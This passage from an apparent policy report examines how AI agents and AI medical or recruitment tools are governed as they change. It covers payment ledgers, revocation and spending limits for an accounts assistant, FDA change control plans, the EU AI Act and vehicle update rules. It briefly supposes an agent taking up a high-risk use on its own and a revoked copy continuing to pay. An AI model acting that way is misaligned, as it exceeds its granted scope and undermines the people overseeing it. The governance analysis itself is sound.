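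Giving each payment an identifier prevents duplicates only if a retry uses the same identifier, and a language model may write a different one after a restart. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found duplicate transactions in all ten trials where they restored an agent after a simulated payment, and in none of the ten where they did not. In the same experiments, a service accepted a spent single-use approval again when it checked only that the approval was genuine, while a service that kept its own list of spent approvals refused it.

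Zhu and Wang's ledger handles the spent approval, but it might not catch the second payment. If the repeated €450 payment has a new identifier, the ledger treats it as a new request and, if enough remains, allows it and deducts another €450. The firm therefore needs software outside the model to create the identifier and save it before the first attempt.

Once money has left the account, the firm can only try to compensate for the mistake, for example by asking for a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that organisations decide in advance whether each type of action can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorisation for actions that can't be compensated at all. A firm can usually recover a mistaken payment from an honest supplier, but often can't recover one from a fraudster. It can also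 send a correction to a message, but the recipient has still read the original.

Lessons can spread in the same way. If the assistant has told a supplier's ordering agent that invoices no longer need order numbers, restoring the assistant won't remove that rule from the supplier's agent. If the vendor has trained an adapter for other customers on the assistant's mistakes, the firm can't restore those customers' systems either. It can tell the supplier and the other customers what was wrong if it kept a record of what it shared and with whom.

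Easy reversal may also make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that developers and users would have less reason to supervise agents if someone else bore the cost of undoing mistakes. It suggests insurance terms such as requiring the user to pay a share of each loss.

### The cost in availability

Under Zhu and Wang's rules, missing information never counts as permission. If the ledger is unreachable for an hour, the accounts assistant cannot pay even a €5 invoice during that time. The proofs cover safety but not progress, so they would also hold for a ledger that refused every payment.

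Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many copies the firm runs and what a delay costs. Ten copies, each with its own daily limit of €2,000, could together overspend by €18,000, while delaying a supplier's payment by an hour usually costs nothing. If the firm runs one assistant and the payment service keeps a single total, this overspending cannot happen, and the firm would mainly gain a clean handover and reliable revocation.

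A firm could reduce the interruptions by letting each copy spend a small amount while the ledger is unreachable. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a similar measure, credentials that work for a fixed number of operations, to limit the damage when revocation arrives late. If the ledger set aside €100 in advance for each of ten copies and a local enforcement point enforced those limits, the total would stay within the grant. But a revoked copy could keep paying until its €100 ran out, so the firm would risk up to €1,000 of payments after revocation.

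## Legal approval of planned changes

An accounts firm can decide how to update its AI assistant, since the money at risk is mostly its own. A company that makes patient monitors needs a public authority's permission to sell them, and may need permission again when it changes the software. Medical device regulators can now approve a described class of future changes along with the device. The company can then make any change in that class without asking again, provided the change passes tests agreed in advance.

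| What the authority approves | What the company does with an update |
| --- | --- |
| One fixed version | Keeps selling the old version |
| Each version separately | Applies again and waits for a decision |
| A class of changes and their tests | Runs the tests, and installs the update if it passes |
| The company's procedure for managing updates | Checks whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and applies again only if it does |

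Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope, which lists the changes that leave a user's grant valid, has the same form as approval of a class of changes. In both cases no outsider has to examine each update, so the protection depends on how narrowly the class is described and how good the tests are.

### The US plan for medical devices

In December 2022 the US Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's authorisation. The manufacturer can then make changes consistent with the plan without filing the new applications they would otherwise require. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

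The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA's reissue of August 2025 keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often updates will happen, whether software or a person will put them into effect, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.
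- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the passing score in advance and keeps the test data out of training.
- The impact assessment compares the device after each change with the original, weighs the benefits and risks, and estimates the effect of all the changes together.

A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain a model on more data, accept images from another make of scanner, or tune the device for a group of patients it already covers. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But significant changes outside an authorised plan usually need a new application, and the FDA can go to court to have a device seized if its manufacturer departs from the plan.

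A manufacturer also generally needs a new application to change the plan, which stops it from lowering the passing score after a bad result. The FDA lets it repeat a failed test if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, but the protocol should limit such repeats.

### A monitor in intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original detects 920 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, and the plan tolerates a loss of 2 percentage points.

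The retrained model cuts false alarms by a third, a statistically clear improvement, and detects 915 of the same emergencies. It catches 20 that the original missed but misses 25 that the original caught, a measured fall in the detection rate of 0.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8. Even the largest loss in that range is within the tolerated limit, so the update passes. The manufacturer records the change, updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and installs the new version without applying to the FDA.

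Next year's version must also come within 2 points of the original, so small losses can't add up. The FDA asks for a comparison with the previous version as well.

In another scenario, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan included neither the new ability nor a way to test predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application. The FDA's example doesn't cover a manufacturer that doesn't disclose the ability while nurses discover it and start to rely on it.

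A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for a patient group named in the plan but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must submit a new application.

### A device updated under its plan

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, both for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set, and the new version could not perform worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, which doesn't learn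 between updates, so its update is a poor guide to devices that would learn continuously.

The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software install its own updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. All the devices in its guidance are hypothetical, so they do not show that any self-updating device is on sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms and that the FDA has authorised no generative ones.

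A plan for a device that learns continuously would also need a way to quantify safety over time, which *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises the FDA's guidance for not specifying. The paper recommends ongoing limits on how far a device's predicted risks may differ from actual outcomes and on how bad its worst results may be.

Another gap arises when a language model acts as a judge and selects which update to adopt. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that an FDA discussion paper published this year raises the question of how to evaluate a machine supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by a judge. The clinical AI paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change.

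### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. A provider, the organisation that places a system on the market under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines the later changes that count as substantial modifications. In simplified form, the definition is

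$$\text{substantial} \iff \neg\,\text{planned} \;\wedge\; (\text{compliance affected} \;\vee\; \text{purpose changed})$$

where "planned" means that the initial assessment foresaw or planned the change. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

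The accounts assistant would not normally be high-risk, because the Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, instead uses the example of a retailer's recruitment tool. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft provided support or input for the project. In the example, the provider assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs.

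| Later change | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The retailer also uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, with data on their attendance | Substantial, if the first assessment didn't anticipate it |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Probably routine if planned, but results could shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear, because the risk can change without any new code or training |
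| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated it |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on the provider's duties.

For recruitment tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no regulator has to agree to its planned changes in advance. This is a much weaker check than the FDA's review. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. A provider could describe them broadly to avoid later assessments, though it would risk an authority disagreeing after the tool was in use.

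Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the recruitment tool wrongly gives older applicants low scores and then learns from the performance of the people the retailer hired. Few older applicants get jobs, so the new data contain little evidence of the mistake, and the next version repeats it. The retailer could break the loop by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the tool rejected.

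Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to release each update, so a self-updating tool could comply. But after several updates, a recruiter who had learned the tool's limits may no longer know them. CERRE lists changes to oversight arrangements among those that could make a modification substantial.

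These duties do not apply yet, so no provider has had to defend a list of planned changes under them. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as recruitment tools, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

Medical devices in Europe must also comply with separate legislation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessing updates often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't change after release. The reform would introduce plans like the FDA's, but only for changes a manufacturer can anticipate when applying.

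### Software updates for vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates to cars and other vehicles. Authorities approve a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must also have a certified system for managing updates. As the software company itemis explains, the manufacturer assesses every update to see whether it affects the existing type approval or requires an extension. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the approval to a set of software versions.

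An update to the music player would normally not affect the type approval, but one that changes how the brakes respond might require an extension. The authority has certified the manufacturer's procedure but hasn't approved any class of brake changes in advance.

This works well when engineers can trace which functions an update affects. It would save less work for a driving model that learns, because new weights could change its behaviour in any situation, so almost every update might affect something the authority had approved.

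The certification company UL Solutions notes that if an update fails or is interrupted, it must be possible to restore the previous state. That protects a driver whose car loses its connection during an update, but it doesn't help when an update installs correctly and makes the car brake too late.

### When a permitted change harms one group

Suppose retraining raises the share of emergencies a monitor detects from 90 to 94 per cent in most patients, but lowers it from 90 to 75 per cent in a group that accounts for a tenth of emergencies. The average still rises from 90 to 92.1 per cent, so the update would pass a protocol that tests only the average.

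The FDA wants test data that represent different patient groups, and asks manufacturers how they will identify changes in subgroups. A check like Fibresolve's would probably catch such a large drop if the protocol named the group. Smaller losses are harder to rule out. With only 100 emergencies from the group, a new version as good as the old one would usually fail a test that allowed a loss of 2 points, because chance differences would be too large. The manufacturer would have to collect more data or allow a larger loss, which would protect the group less.

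The AI Act's exemption covers changes in performance that the provider determined in advance. It arguably would not cover an unplanned fall to 75 per cent, even though the retraining was planned. This gives the affected patients a legal argument, but they can use it only after someone has noticed the harm.

Updating one product can also cause harm through another that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set the alarm threshold on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a high score means, so the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse. Each product has its own assessment, but testing either one alone could miss the problem, so the hospital would need to test them together.

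### When permitted changes add up

The FDA's comparison with the original device limits how far anything the protocol measures can decline. The impact assessment must also cover the combined effect of all the planned changes, but the manufacturer writes it before making any of them. Retraining may be listed once in the plan but happen hundreds of times.

In the US, a manufacturer can seek clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on the market. If the marketed device has been changed under a plan, the law also requires the manufacturer to compare its device with the version that existed before those changes. But once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, that version can serve as the reference, so the reference can move with each new clearance. When reviewing the later application, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't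 intend to review the earlier permitted changes again.

The recruitment tool's purpose can shift in the same way. The tool was assessed for entry-level jobs such as cashier, but the retailer might extend it to supervisors, then to store managers and head-office staff. Each step stays within recruitment, and CERRE considers it unclear when an expansion within one listed use becomes substantial.

CERRE suggests that authorities could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification, though this would add to providers' work. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes changes that accumulate up to a limit from those that accumulate without limit. A plan could set such a limit, for example by requiring a new assessment once the tool ranks more than 5 per cent of a fixed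 set of applicants differently from how the assessed version ranked them.

### An agent whose uses nobody can list

A company may license a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and a manager may use it to compare job candidates. Nobody has assessed the assistant for recruitment, so there is no baseline against which to judge a change. CERRE sees this as a basic limit of the AI Act's rules on modification.

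The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover systems that providers present as broadly applicable. According to the newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the intended purpose of such a system will include high-risk uses unless the provider consistently limits or excludes them. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

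Providers would therefore have to restrict their systems or accept the high-risk duties. An agent might still take up a high-risk task on its own while pursuing a broader goal. The Act makes a third party responsible when that party changes a system's purpose, but CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to cases where no person decided to make the change.

### Whether to extend the plans

The first argument for extending change plans to general-purpose systems is that they can be updated too often for any authority to review each version. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's produces roughly 1,750 versions a year. Under a plan, the developer would at least have to commit to its tests before seeing the results.

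If updates are forbidden, a model becomes less accurate as the world changes. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans for changes, regulation could delay improvements that would help patients. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls such plans the "regulatory hinge" for medical agents that improve themselves.

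These arguments are convincing for medical devices. The FDA can review a plan because it describes a few specific changes to a device with one intended use. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its updates are not confined to a few specific changes. An update could make the model better at programming but worse at giving medical advice, and no set of tests covers everything people ask it to do. A plan broad enough to allow ordinary training would permit almost any change in behaviour, while a narrow plan would soon force the developer to apply for approval again.

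General-purpose assistants also have no initial approval to which a plan for later changes could be attached, because neither the US nor the EU requires an authority to approve them before release. Lawmakers would have to create that approval, along with a body able to monitor assistants after release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judges that even the FDA is stronger at reviewing devices before sale than at monitoring them later, and a system with open-ended uses would depend more on monitoring.

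Approving plans for particular uses would be more workable. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model could list its planned changes, test them on past applications and set limits for each group of applicants. Replacing the underlying model would be one of the listed changes and would require the most extensive tests. The model's developer would have to announce each replacement and keep the old version available until the tests were complete.

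For an agent with open-ended uses, a plan could cover the agent's permissions instead of its abilities. It would list the tools and data the agent may use and how much it may spend, and require approval to extend these limits. The agent could learn freely within them. An outside body could test the limits much as it would test the accounts assistant's payment service. But the regulator would still need separate tests for abilities, such as persuasion, that are dangerous even without new permissions.
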